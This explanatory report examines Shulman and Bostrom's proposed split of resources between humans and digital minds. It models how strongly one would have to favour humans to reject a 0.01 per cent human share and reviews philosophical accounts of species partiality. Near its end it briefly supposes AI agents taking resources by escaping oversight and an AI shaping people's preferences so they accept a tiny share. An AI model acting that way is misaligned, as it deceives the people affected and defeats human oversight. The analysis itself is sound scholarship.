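# Favouring humans over digital minds: how much partiality it takes to reject a tiny human share

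## What is the proposed split, and what does it mean to favour humans?

A digital mind runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally for its own sake. People disagree about whether any exist today, but philosophers have begun to ask how humans should share the world with them if they come, and how to divide the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence might bring. One answer is that digital minds should get nearly all of it, because the total would be so large that even the very small share left for humans would make every human rich. This goes against a common conviction that people may, or must, look after their own kind first. How far the two conflict depends on the details of the proposal and on what kind of favouring is meant.

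Working at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compared three policies:

- (A) humans get 100 per cent of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

A super-beneficiary is a being far better than any human at turning resources into well-being. Option C is the split.

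For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. If every unit of resources buys the same amount of digital well-being, withholding one ten-thousandth of the resources loses one ten-thousandth of the value. From an ordinary human perspective, they write, C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A. Humans would then give up 99.99 per cent of the resources but lose at most a tenth of the value. This is possible because Shulman and Bostrom expect total resources to be many orders of magnitude greater than today's. In an economy ten thousand times as large as the present one, 0.01 per cent equals everything that humans produce now.

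Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the step from great wealth to "90+%", as a critic objected in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Presumably they assume that extra resources do a person less and less good once that person is very well off. The critic recalled that Bostrom had once accepted that advanced technology might open up new and expensive ways for humans to live extremely well. If it did, the missing 99.99 per cent of resources would matter more to humans, so the "90+%" figure depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources to humans declines.

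If both estimates are right and nobody knows whether A or B will prevail, the case for compromise is strong. Someone who cares only about humans, and counts B as worthless, does better with a guaranteed C than with a gamble between A and B unless the chance of A is above 90 per cent. A total utilitarian who sees almost no value in A should take C unless the chance of B is above 99.99 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for preferring C in advance. It hedges against either side being wrong about what matters, and it reflects people's differing moral views. It also makes sense as a bargain, because parties who might otherwise fight over everything can each secure most of what they want.

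The human share of 0.01 per cent under C is an illustration. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the three options and then lists some possible minimum levels for humans, with a weaker case for each higher level. These include an extremely good life for everybody, a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for each person, and control by existing humanity of a significant fraction of the whole, for example 10 per cent. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to 0.0008 per cent, which is less than a tenth of the human share under C, while 10 per cent is a thousand times that share.

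### Why digital minds might have the stronger claim

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes by which digital minds might get more out of resources than humans do. The most basic is copying. Once one digital mind exists, its makers can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and they can build more hardware for as long as the hardware's output covers its cost. The digital population could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

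Digital minds may also be cheap to keep. They need no housing, food or medicine, and the price of computing has fallen enormously. In one example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is equally good for all of them, using the energy for the digital minds produces 120 times as much good life. Digital minds might also live faster. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, but up to a point the cost rises roughly in proportion to the extra experience, so a single digital mind could keep turning money into more life long after a rich human had run out of useful things to buy.

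The Forum critic objected that copying does not belong on this list, because a large number of digital minds would produce a lot of well-being without any one of them being more efficient than a human. The critic is right about the definition, but copying still matters to the argument. Once existing minds have all the resources they can use, the rest can be spent on new minds, so total well-being keeps rising in proportion to resources. The critic also complained that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the trend in hardware prices, and that evidence is still missing.

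Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which are beings with higher moral status than humans. The arguments for C need only the weaker assumption that digital minds have at least the moral status of humans.

### Creating digital minds and sharing with them

Spending resources on new minds improves the world only if adding happy lives improves it, and many people doubt that. On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties to those who exist and no duty to bring anyone else into existence. This view permits us not to create super-beneficiaries, and gives us a duty not to create them if their arrival would harm existing humans. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who similarly argued that humans have reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater status, power and potential for well-being. Shulman and Bostrom object that the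 strict view would also remove any reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The Forum critic replied that one can reject the strict view and still think that adding a happy person is neutral. This reply seems sound, so one can refuse to create digital minds and still have reason to limit climate change for future generations.

Once digital minds exist, they have interests, and a person-affecting view covers them too. A simple utilitarian would then give them everything and, if humans had no further use, let humanity perish. Less extreme principles also cause trouble. If fast-copying digital minds had as good a claim to a universal basic income as humans, an equal payment would sink towards what a digital mind needs, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Aiming for equal benefit would be no better for humans, since the same money might support a digital mind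 for a year but a human for only a day. The critic pointed out that welfare states already pay more to disabled people because they need more, and that paying humans more on the same ground need not be unfair discrimination. This argument addresses what humans need to survive, but not how much more they could claim.

People might agree to C before any digital minds exist, but a population made up almost wholly of digital minds would have to respect it afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom consider maintaining the arrangement a greater challenge than agreeing to it. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve it.

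### Dividing everything, or only what is new

"0.01 per cent to humans" can describe two arrangements. In the first, humans receive a ten-thousandth of all resources, including those already owned. In the second, humans keep what they have and digital minds receive nearly all future wealth. Shulman and Bostrom state C in the first form, but they also defend "preserved human property rights" as a practical compromise, which is closer to the second.

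Dividing everything and dividing only what humans don't already own could give each side the same amount, but they raise different moral questions. Dividing everything may mean taking things from people. Many deontological theories, which judge actions by duties and rights as well as by results, treat giving away your own possessions as admirable but optional, and forbid giving away other people's. If humans keep what they have, this objection no longer applies. An objector would have to claim a right to wealth that nobody has yet produced, or to resources that nobody yet owns. Much of the future's wealth would fit this description, since most resources, even within the solar system, are in outer space, and Bostrom and Shulman observe that existing property arrangements offer no stable framework there.

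However, humans already own shares in the companies and machines that would produce the new wealth. If owners keep the returns on their property, much of that wealth goes to humans by default, and moving nearly all of it to digital minds would again mean that some people give something up or lose it. The second arrangement takes nothing from humans only if they have no prior right to those returns.

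### Forms of favouring

Partiality means giving some individuals' interests more weight because of one's relation to them, regardless of their own characteristics. It can take several forms, which have different consequences for a tiny human share.

Extra weight is the easiest form of favouring to calculate with. Each unit of human welfare counts *w* times as much as a unit of digital welfare, and the best division is the one with the largest weighted total. At *w* = 1 there is no favouring. In the energy example, *w* has to exceed 120 before one human month outweighs a year for ten digital minds. The break-even weight for the whole split is the value of *w* above which this kind of view would give humans more than the split does.

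A duty to fellow humans differs in kind from giving their welfare extra weight. A father who neglects his daughter wrongs her, beyond undervaluing her welfare in a sum. What a duty to fellow humans implies about the split depends on its content. A small share of an enormous total might fully meet a duty to ensure that no human lives in want, but fall far short of a duty to get as much as one can for humans.

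An agent-centred prerogative is a permission, which is weaker than a duty. It lets people favour their own concerns up to some limit, even when the overall result is worse. Humans who have this prerogative but no duty to favour humans may insist on more than 0.01 per cent, but they do nothing wrong if they accept that share.

Absolute priority goes much further. It amounts to an infinite *w*, so no gain to digital minds, however large, can make up for any loss to humans. Someone with this view must reject C as long as one more unit of resources would do any human any good.

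People can also deny that digital minds count, which may lead to the same policy without any partiality. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, maintains that current AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), though he says he would change his mind if new evidence emerged. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats the question as open. The weakness of denial as a defence of human privilege is that it gives no reason to put humans first once a machine turns out to have experiences. Suleyman's fallback is that developers should not build conscious AI, which leaves open how humans should share with digital minds if someone does build them.

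Partiality differs from a claim about moral status, which concerns whether and how much a being matters for its own sake. If a fire traps two children and a mother can reach only one, hardly anyone would blame her for saving her daughter, and her choice does not imply that the other child matters less. Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about parents, who can have special obligations to their own children while recognising that other children have equal status. If the other child's father were the rescuer, partiality would favour saving his own child. Status does not vary with the rescuer, so if the daughter really mattered more, the father too ought to save her.

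In a variant of the rescue case, a digital mind on a server in the same house takes the place of the second child. If a human rescuer should save the girl because she is a fellow human, a digital rescuer may by the same reasoning save the digital mind. If the girl has the higher status, the digital rescuer should save her too. This matters for the split because humans may not be the ones who decide it. If digital minds make up nearly the whole population and run most institutions, partiality would entitle them to favour one another, and humans who had relied on partiality alone would have little basis for objecting.

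### When digital minds might come, and how many

Digital minds with welfare remain hypothetical. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and the small field that studies digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that such systems are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that they will ever exist. The median estimates for their arrival were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

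Respondents also estimated how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. On the median answers, digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion, more than a hundred times the present human population, within ten. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the average for the first billion to 89 years, even without those who answered "never". When asked what share of digital welfare would belong, ten years on, to minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity, respondents most often answered zero, and the median was 7.5 per cent. The survey thus lends more support to the argument from numbers than to the argument from super-beneficiaries, at least for the first decade. A fifth of those who answered expected digital welfare to be negative on balance. If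 they are right, the case for both B and C is weaker, since each assumes that resources given to digital minds turn into well-being.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems could have observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, that make them look like candidates for moral concern. He sets aside whether they would be conscious and leaves open how many would have any welfare. One of his methods adds up likely uses, from virtual friends to robot workers, and the other projects the supply of chips. Together they suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range spans several orders of magnitude. Demand for person-like AI is more likely than computing power to limit the number. These estimates cover the next few decades,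 whereas Shulman and Bostrom have in mind a much later and vastly richer economy.

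## How strongly must one favour humans before 0.01 per cent is too little?

Of the ways to favour humans, giving their welfare extra weight is the one that allows an exact answer. Someone who multiplies human welfare by *w* will accept the split at some values of *w* and reject it at others. A small model shows where the threshold is and what changes it. The model is an illustration original to this report, and it uses round figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

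### The model

Let *N* humans receive a fraction *s* of total yearly resources *R* and share it equally, so that each consumes *c* = *sR*/*N*. Each has welfare *u*(*c*), which rises ever more slowly with consumption because one person can use only so much. Digital minds receive the rest, (1 − *s*)*R*, and turn each unit into *b* units of welfare. This rate stays constant because extra resources can always support new minds.

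For someone who puts weight *w* on humans, the best division is the one that maximises

*w*·*N*·*u*(*c*) + *b*(1 − *s*)*R*.

Moving one unit of resources from digital minds to a human costs *b* units of digital welfare. The human gains *u*′(*c*), the welfare that one more unit brings to a person who already consumes *c*, and the weight turns this into *w*·*u*′(*c*). The transfer is worth making as long as *w*·*u*′(*c*) is larger than *b*. As humans get richer *u*′(*c*) falls, and the transfers should stop when

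*w*·*u*′(*c*) = *b*.

Under this condition, the best consumption per human depends on the weight, on how well digital minds use resources, and on how fast human welfare flattens as consumption rises, but not on total resources. If the economy became a thousand times larger, each human should still get the same amount, so the human share should shrink to a thousandth of what it was. For any finite weight *w*, the best human share therefore falls below 0.01 per cent once the economy is large enough.

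Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, applies similar reasoning to a single rich person. After highly capable AI arrives, society's decision-makers may be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. Most of them want things for themselves, and those wants are quickly satisfied. Most also have some wish to do good, which is satisfied slowly or never. Even if that wish is weak, they would eventually spend nearly all their money on it.

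Substituting human consumption under the split, *c* = 0.0001*R*/*N*, into the same condition and solving for *w* gives the break-even weight, *b*/*u*′(*c*).

### Break-even weights

Let today's average consumption per person be 1 and the human population stay at its current size. Let a person's welfare from consumption *c* be *u*(*c*) = *a*·ln(*c*), plus a constant that doesn't affect the division. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The marginal welfare of consumption is *a*/*c*.

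Suppose a year of digital life uses 0.01, a hundredth of what the average human now consumes, and yields welfare *a*. Shulman and Bostrom use a similar ratio in their energy example, where a digital year takes 1/120 of the energy of a human one. Then *b* is 100*a*, and the break-even weight is 100*a* divided by *a*/*c*, or 100*c*.

| Economy compared with today's | Consumption per human, 0.01% of everything | Break-even weight | Consumption per human, existing income plus 0.01% of the rest | Break-even weight |
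|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 10 million times | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,001 | 100,100 |

In an economy 100 times as large as today's, the slightest preference for humans is enough to reject giving them 0.01 per cent of everything. That is reasonable, because they would be living on a hundredth of what they consume now. They would remain poorer than today until the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which takes about 310 years at 3 per cent annual growth and about 35 years at 30 per cent. If humans instead keep what they have and receive 0.01 per cent of the rest, they never become poorer than today, and the break-even weight never falls below 100.

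In the largest economy, the break-even weight is 100,000. Someone who thinks 0.01 per cent is too little in that economy would have to prefer a gain for one human to the same gain for each of 99,999 digital minds.

As the world gets richer, a person with a fixed weight can therefore go from thinking 0.01 per cent is too little for humans to thinking it is too much. With *w* = 1,000, the best level of human consumption is 10 times today's. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, this takes 0.1 per cent of resources, ten times what the split gives humans. In an economy 10 million times the size of today's, it takes 0.0001 per cent, a hundredth of what the split gives them. Even in the smaller economy, where such a person rejects the split, the disagreement is over only 0.09 per cent of resources.

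The assumption that a digital year yields welfare *a* is modest. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), a study of growth that counts additional people as a benefit, values an extra year of life at nearly three times a year's consumption per head, on average across countries since 1960. On a logarithmic curve, this makes an average human year now worth about 3*a* and puts zero welfare, where life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, at about a twentieth of today's consumption. If a digital year is as good as an average human year now, every break-even weight in the table triples. On this calibration, a human who lives on 0.01 is also well below the zero point.

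None of these weights measures partiality alone, since the best division depends only on the ratio of *b* to *w*. Someone who is sure digital minds have feelings but counts humans a hundred times as much will choose the same division as someone who favours nobody but thinks there is only a one in a hundred chance that digital minds feel anything, and discounts their welfare accordingly. A wish to give humans a larger share may come from loyalty, from doubt about machine consciousness, or from a low estimate of how much welfare a digital mind can get from a unit of resources.

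That last estimate may never be firm. Hammitt (2026), discussing the weights economists give to gains for rich and poor people, notes that there is no objective way to compare different individuals' well-being and concludes that people must choose the weights by judgement. Comparing a human with a program is harder still, and some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that it makes sense to credit a mind with a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. Others suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. This second doubt matters less for the model, because the extra resources can support more minds of ordinary size instead of larger ones.

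### Does digital welfare really rise in a straight line?

The assumption that *b* is constant is moral as well as technical. It holds if a world with twice as many equally happy digital minds contains twice as much of what matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and the risk of extinction, contrasts two goals that a very powerful AI might pursue on behalf of humans. With the total, or Benthamite, goal, the AI would care about both the number of people and how well each one lives. With the average, or Millian, goal, it would ignore numbers and prefer a small population, which it could achieve by anything from birth control to killing. For someone who takes the average view of digital minds, adding a mind of average happiness adds no value, so the worthwhile uses for resources are limited.

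Suppose instead that the number of digital minds stays at some figure *D*, because the law limits copying or because only existing minds count, and that their welfare follows the same logarithmic curve as ours. The best human share is then *wN*/(*wN* + *D*), which does not depend on the size of the economy or the low cost of digital life. Without partiality, eight billion humans should get 0.01 per cent only if there are about 80 trillion digital minds. With one trillion, the human share should be 0.8 per cent, eighty times their share under the split.

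Even if the value of filling the universe with happy minds levels off at some ceiling, this usually makes little practical difference, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which very likely contains many other civilisations, then anything that starts from Earth adds only a tiny amount, and value is almost linear over so small a range. The levelling off matters only if the ceiling applies to the difference our own civilisation makes, and only if that ceiling is low.

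### Is 0.01 per cent really 90 per cent as good?

Whether the split really gives humans "90+%" of the value of having everything, as Shulman and Bostrom estimate, depends on the shape of *u*.

Let *G* be consumption per head when humans get everything, divided by the level at which life has zero welfare. Under the split humans have a ten-thousandth of that, *G*/10,000. On the logarithmic curve their welfare is ln(*G*/10,000) instead of ln(*G*), and as a fraction this comes to

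1 − 4/log₁₀(*G*).

The 4 comes from the four zeros in 10,000. At *G* = 10⁸, the split is worth half as much to humans as having everything. For it to be worth 90 per cent as much, *G* has to be 10⁴⁰.

Some rough physics gives a sense of that number. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If consumption rose in step with energy, and eight billion people had the Sun's whole output, *G* would be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the split would be worth a little over 70 per cent. Forethought estimates that our civilisation could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. With a hundred billion Sun-like stars in each, *G* would be about 10³⁶, and the split would be worth 89 per cent. So on this curve the claim comes close to holding only if the wealth of the whole reachable universe is being divided, which Shulman and Bostrom may well have had in mind.

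If the welfare curve flattens faster, far less wealth is enough. Economists describe how fast it flattens with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 2 to the power γ. The logarithm has γ = 1. With γ = 2, welfare is *u* = 1 − *z*/*c*, where *c* is consumption and *z* is the zero-welfare level, so welfare never rises above 1 however rich a person becomes. The table shows the value of the split to humans as a percentage of the value of having everything.

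| *G* | γ = 1 (logarithm) | γ = 1.2 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 20% | 41% | 90% |
| 10⁸ | 50% | 86% | 99.99% |
| 10¹⁴ | 71% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The logarithm is thus the exception. Any γ clearly above 1 puts a ceiling on human welfare, and a ten-thousandth of a very large fortune is enough to bring people most of the way to it. Published estimates of γ average about 1.6, and at that value the "90+%" claim holds once *G* passes roughly 460,000. But those estimates come from the choices of people with ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about somebody who owns a galaxy.

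Jones, a co-author of *Population and Welfare*, found that the same number, γ, also determines how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for AI-driven growth. With logarithmic welfare, the gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ of 2 or more, his models justify only a much smaller risk, because enormous wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. Anyone who would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for vast riches can't consistently claim that a ten-thousandth of those riches would be nearly as good, unless the riches are of cosmic size.

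A curve that flattens faster than the logarithm can also raise the break-even weight. With γ = 2, if a digital year is as good as an average human year today, the break-even weight is 300 in an economy 10,000 times today's, the same as on the logarithmic curve. In an economy 10 million times today's, it is 300 million, compared with 300,000 on the logarithmic curve.

Human wants may not level off at all as resources grow. Forethought points out that a person's self-interested wants could coherently grow in proportion to resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies. For that person, a 0.01 per cent share is worth only 0.01 per cent as much as having everything. By Forethought's rough estimate, billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year, which suggests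 that great wealth does not by itself exhaust people's private uses for money. This is weak evidence about welfare, though, since much of the rest is reinvested and may do its owners little good.

### If the human population can grow

So far the model has fixed the number of humans but let digital minds multiply. The result is very different if humans can multiply too. Suppose that extra resources can support additional humans, that each lives as people do on average today and uses 1 unit of resources a year, and that a year of digital life is equally good but uses 0.01 units. Human welfare then also rises linearly with resources, but digital minds produce 100 times as much welfare per unit.

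If value rises in a straight line with resources for both humans and digital minds, the best split is all or nothing. Every unit beyond what existing people need should go to digital minds if *w* is below 100, and every unit should go to humans if *w* is above 100. The size of the economy does not matter, because the return on the last unit is the same as the return on the first. In an economy 10 million times today's, 0.01 per cent would support 8 trillion people at the present standard of living, yet someone with *w* = 101 would still want the whole economy to go to humans, which would support 80 quadrillion.

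The human-only outcome becomes better than the split once *w* exceeds 100, but its advantage grows gradually. At *w* = 101 the split is still worth 99 per cent of the human-only outcome, because the digital minds' welfare counts for nearly as much as that of the humans they displace. At *w* = 1,000 it is worth about 10 per cent, and at 10,000 about 1 per cent.

The threshold of 100 rises if digital minds need fewer resources and falls if the planner accepts a larger number of poorer people. On the logarithmic curve with the calibration from Adhami and colleagues, human life yields the most welfare per unit of resources at about a seventh of today's consumption, where the threshold is about 41. The threshold would fall much further, towards 1, if people could upload themselves to computer hardware, make copies and still count as human, because they would then need about the same resources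 as other digital minds. Almost any preference for humans would then justify giving them all the resources.

This case matters only if adding more humans, as opposed to making existing humans better off, would make the world better. The reasons for thinking so are not mathematical.

### If each group has a claim to a share

A different way to favour humans is to think that humanity as a body is entitled to some part of what there is, whatever the amount. Let α be the strength of the human claim and 1 − α that of the digital claim, and choose the division that maximises

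α·ln(*s*) + (1 − α)·ln(1 − *s*).

Here halving humanity's share is equally bad whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Setting the gain from a slightly larger human share, α/*s*, equal to the loss to digital minds, (1 − α)/(1 − *s*), gives *s* = α. Total resources drop out again, but this time the best human share is fixed, just as two peoples with equal claims should divide the world in half at any level of wealth. If α is above 0.0001, a human share of 0.01 per cent is therefore too little.

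A view on which humans have a claim as a group can therefore reject a 0.01 per cent human share with almost no partiality. Someone who thinks digital minds have 99 per cent of the claim and humans 1 per cent would still want humans to get a hundred times what the split gives them. One could arrive at 0.01 per cent by making claims proportional to numbers in a world where digital minds outnumber humans 10,000 to one, but that gives up the idea that the claim belongs to the group.

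Bargaining is formally similar but can give a different result. The Nash bargaining rule from game theory picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. Suppose that without a deal digital minds get nothing and humans are left at zero welfare, that digital welfare is linear in resources, and that *G* is 10⁸. If human welfare is logarithmic, humans should get about 6 per cent, six hundred times the 0.01 per cent share. With γ = 2, the rule gives them 1/√*G*, which is exactly 0.01 per cent here and falls as *G* rises. People whose wants are easy to satisfy have little reason to press for more. Forethought adds that the date of the bargain matters. People who bargain now might get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources, but once they are very rich, what they still want may grow in step with resources, so that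 small shares no longer satisfy them.

Satiable wants also make trade between moral views promising. Forethought imagines most people wanting a pleasant, familiar utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians wanting as much welfare as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, and each would come very close to what it considers the best outcome. The Milky Way would be one galaxy in 20 billion, a far smaller share than 0.01 per cent, which would be two million galaxies. Forethought expects little gain from trade when both sides' wants are linear, as in the growing-population case above.

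### Absolute priority and zero weight

Absolute priority for humans (an infinite *w*) gives them everything, because none of the curves used above ever becomes completely flat. Giving digital minds no weight (*b* = 0) has the same result.

Giving humans absolute priority and giving digital minds no weight lead to different conclusions if human welfare stops rising at some level of consumption. Suppose that consumption beyond 1,000 times today's level does a person no good. In an economy 10 million times the size of today's, a 0.01 per cent share gives humans exactly that much. Someone who gives humans absolute priority then has every reason to let digital minds have the rest, while someone who gives digital minds no weight has no reason to care what happens to it.

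Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include a weight of this sort in a model of an economy full of AI agents. Their measure of total welfare is the welfare humans get from consumption plus λ times the value of the resources that agents use up outside human control, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, which they call the parasite view, those resources are pure waste. At λ = 1, the successor view, AI systems count as humanity's descendants, and even the collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the agents gain enough.

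In the terms used here, λ is 1/*w*. Whether to accept the split depends on values of λ between the two ends of the scale, though Catalini and colleagues describe the policy problem as a binary choice between those ends. With the figures in the first table, a person with λ = 0.001 should reject 0.01 per cent of everything when the economy is 10,000 times today's size and accept it at 10 million times. Their λ also applies to what agents take by escaping oversight, so it does not bear directly on resources that humans agree to hand over.

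### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that total resources are the same whoever receives them. If the wealth exists only because digital minds produce it, an economy that gave them nothing might be far smaller, and humans would lose less by accepting the split, or even gain. The model also assumes that the human share is divided equally. With unequal ownership, many people could be poor even if average human consumption were 1,000 times today's.

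Digital lives might be bad on balance, in which case *b* is negative and the formula allocates nothing to them at any weight. A more awkward problem is that the formula leaves open who is being counted. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on whether standard welfare economics survives advanced AI, argues that when systems can rewrite themselves, welfare comparisons depend on a rule about what counts as the same agent, and perhaps on an institution to decide it. Relatedly, an AI able to shape human preferences could make people content with 0.01 per cent, and their contentment would then be poor evidence that the share is enough.

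Ownership, promises and special duties to fellow humans have no place in the model either, since it compares only amounts of welfare.

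## Does belonging to the same species create special obligations?

A woman visiting her father in hospital would let him down if she spent the hour with a lonelier patient in the next bed instead. She has an associative duty to him, meaning a special duty that comes from their valuable relationship. If all humans had this kind of relationship with one another, they would have a reason, not counted in the weighted sums, to look after human interests.

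### Where special duties come from

An attachment to someone can change what a person may do. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a rescuer on a pier with two people drowning on the left and one on the right, who has time to save only one side. Normally she ought to save the two. If the one on the right is her brother, it seems that she may save him instead, and some philosophers would say that she must. Only a duty to favour humans, not just a permission, could forbid a generous human negotiator from accepting a split that leaves humans a tiny share.

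In a 1997 essay, Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake involves seeing the friend's needs as a source of responsibilities that a stranger's needs do not create. He concluded that a relationship creates special responsibilities when the people in it have good reason to value it, whether or not they chose it. This includes the relationship between parents and children, but not the one between a blackmailer and his victim.

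Niko Kolodny puts more weight on the past. In his account, love is a way of valuing a relationship, and the history two people share makes their relationship the particular one it is. Nina Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny does not explain why or how shared history matters, and so cannot defend his claims about which relationships call for partiality. She proposes that shared history matters because people with a common past have influenced each other.

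Keller argues in *Partiality* (2013) that our reasons for partiality come from the importance of the other person. A daughter visiting her father in hospital is thinking about him, not about the value of having a father. On Keller's view, his own importance gives her the reason to care for him, and their relationship explains only why that reason applies to her and not to every passing visitor. Keller contrasts this with a "projects view", which traces reasons of partiality to the place people have in our own aims and commitments.

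These accounts differ on what a bond among all humans would require. If special obligations come from our projects, humanity has a claim only on those who care about it. Scheffler's account requires something worth valuing in being human together, and Kolodny's requires a history. Keller's is the hardest for a defender of human privilege, because a digital mind that is a person has the same kind of importance as a human stranger. Something about the species would have to explain why that importance gives us a special reason to favour the stranger but not the digital mind.

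### From the nation to the species

The nation is a closer model than friendship or family for a bond among all humans, because no one knows more than a tiny fraction of humanity. In a 1997 essay that Pugh and colleagues draw on, Thomas Hurka argued that partiality towards a group depends on how much good its members have produced together and on how far they have interacted and built up a shared history. A former SS soldier may not favour an old comrade on the basis of their shared past, because that past was evil. A husband has no reason to favour a perfect clone of his wife, because he has no history with the clone, even though she has all his wife's good qualities.

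Fellow citizens are mostly strangers, so a nation has little of the close interaction that a marriage has. Hurka thinks the good they have produced together can partly make up for this. People who have never met may together have created a national health service, and an achievement of that size can justify some partiality among them, though less than if they also knew one another.

Pugh and colleagues extend this to the species. Their subject is human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities, rather than digital minds. Opponents of enhancement often say that human nature is valuable in itself, but struggle to explain why something produced by blind evolution should be valuable. Pugh and colleagues offer them a different argument, that people may protect human nature because it is theirs. The idea is close to G. A. Cohen's defence of keeping valuable things that already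 exist.

They argue that humans share a cultural and biological history during which they developed the capacities that make them persons. In this literature, a person is a self-aware, reasoning being of any species. Chimpanzees share the earlier part of our biological history, and dogs and horses have taken part in our culture, but only humans share the period when those capacities emerged. In a companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), the same three philosophers add the other part of Hurka's account. Humanity has produced science, art and a great deal of human welfare, and most people think that this outweighs the evil it has done.

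The analogy between fellow citizens and fellow humans is loose. A country's citizens pay into the same treasury and vote in the same elections, whereas for most of the past, people on different continents did not know of each other. Many of the achievements that Pugh and colleagues credit to humanity belong to particular societies, which sometimes shared them and sometimes used them to conquer their neighbours. All humans share an older, mostly biological bond, which is descent from the people in whom language and reasoning developed. Descent alone is a much less obvious source of duties than building a health service together.

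The companion paper also gives a forward-looking argument. John Cottingham, a philosopher who defended partiality in the 1980s, proposed that a form of favouritism is justifiable if it would have a place in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. Pugh and colleagues suggest that loyalty to humanity might meet this test. People share a cultural enterprise with others they will never meet, and much of what gives their lives meaning would vanish if those others did. For example, a novelist needs readers, and a scientist needs somebody to carry on the work. This argument doesn't rest on ancestry, but Pugh and colleagues concede that it may give people no reason for partiality if they expect no benefit from it, which would leave them only the shared past as a reason.

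### Two fires

Bernard Williams observed that people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building will rush to help without asking anything more about them. He took this as evidence that being human is a reason in itself. Pugh and colleagues reply that if the humans inside were permanently unconscious, the call to send every available fire engine would be much less compelling. In the original story, then, people were probably responding to the thought of *persons* inside.

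Pugh and colleagues then imagine that the fire threatens a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another. The rescuer can reach only one of them. They believe she has a moral obligation to save the alien. They think her reason is the alien's own value, and not a form of partiality such as loyalty to a club of persons.

In Pugh and colleagues' other case, a human rescuer chooses between a human and an alien who are both persons. They find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. The two have the same capacities, so nothing about the victims themselves could justify the preference. If it is permissible, the justification must be a relation between the rescuer and the human, and they suggest shared history.

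The fire with the unconscious human shows less than it seems to about how strongly people favour humans. Someone who will never wake up has little or nothing to gain from rescue, while the alien stands to lose everything. Even a rescuer with a very strong preference for humans could save the alien, because a large multiple of almost nothing is still small. Measuring the strength of that preference would require cases in which both victims have something to lose and the amounts vary, such as a human who will lose a leg and an alien who will die, or one human and two aliens. On the pier, a brother can outweigh two strangers, but hardly anyone would say the same of a man whose only connection to the rescuer is that he belongs to her species and the other two do not.

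The permission to save the human rather than the alien does not show that shared history justifies the choice. When two claims are equally strong, a rescuer may toss a coin or choose on almost any ground, perhaps even who is nearer the door. A real reason to favour humans would have to justify saving the human even when the alien's claim was slightly stronger, and Pugh and colleagues do not claim that shared history does so.

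### How much such a reason could justify

They call the reason to be partial to humanity "very weak", and think it applies only after we have met our more stringent duties to non-human persons. They suggest that the reasons that come from a being's own qualities might even take lexical priority, which means that they come first however small the stakes. In the companion paper, loyalty to humans acts as a "tie-breaker" between the human person and the alien person.

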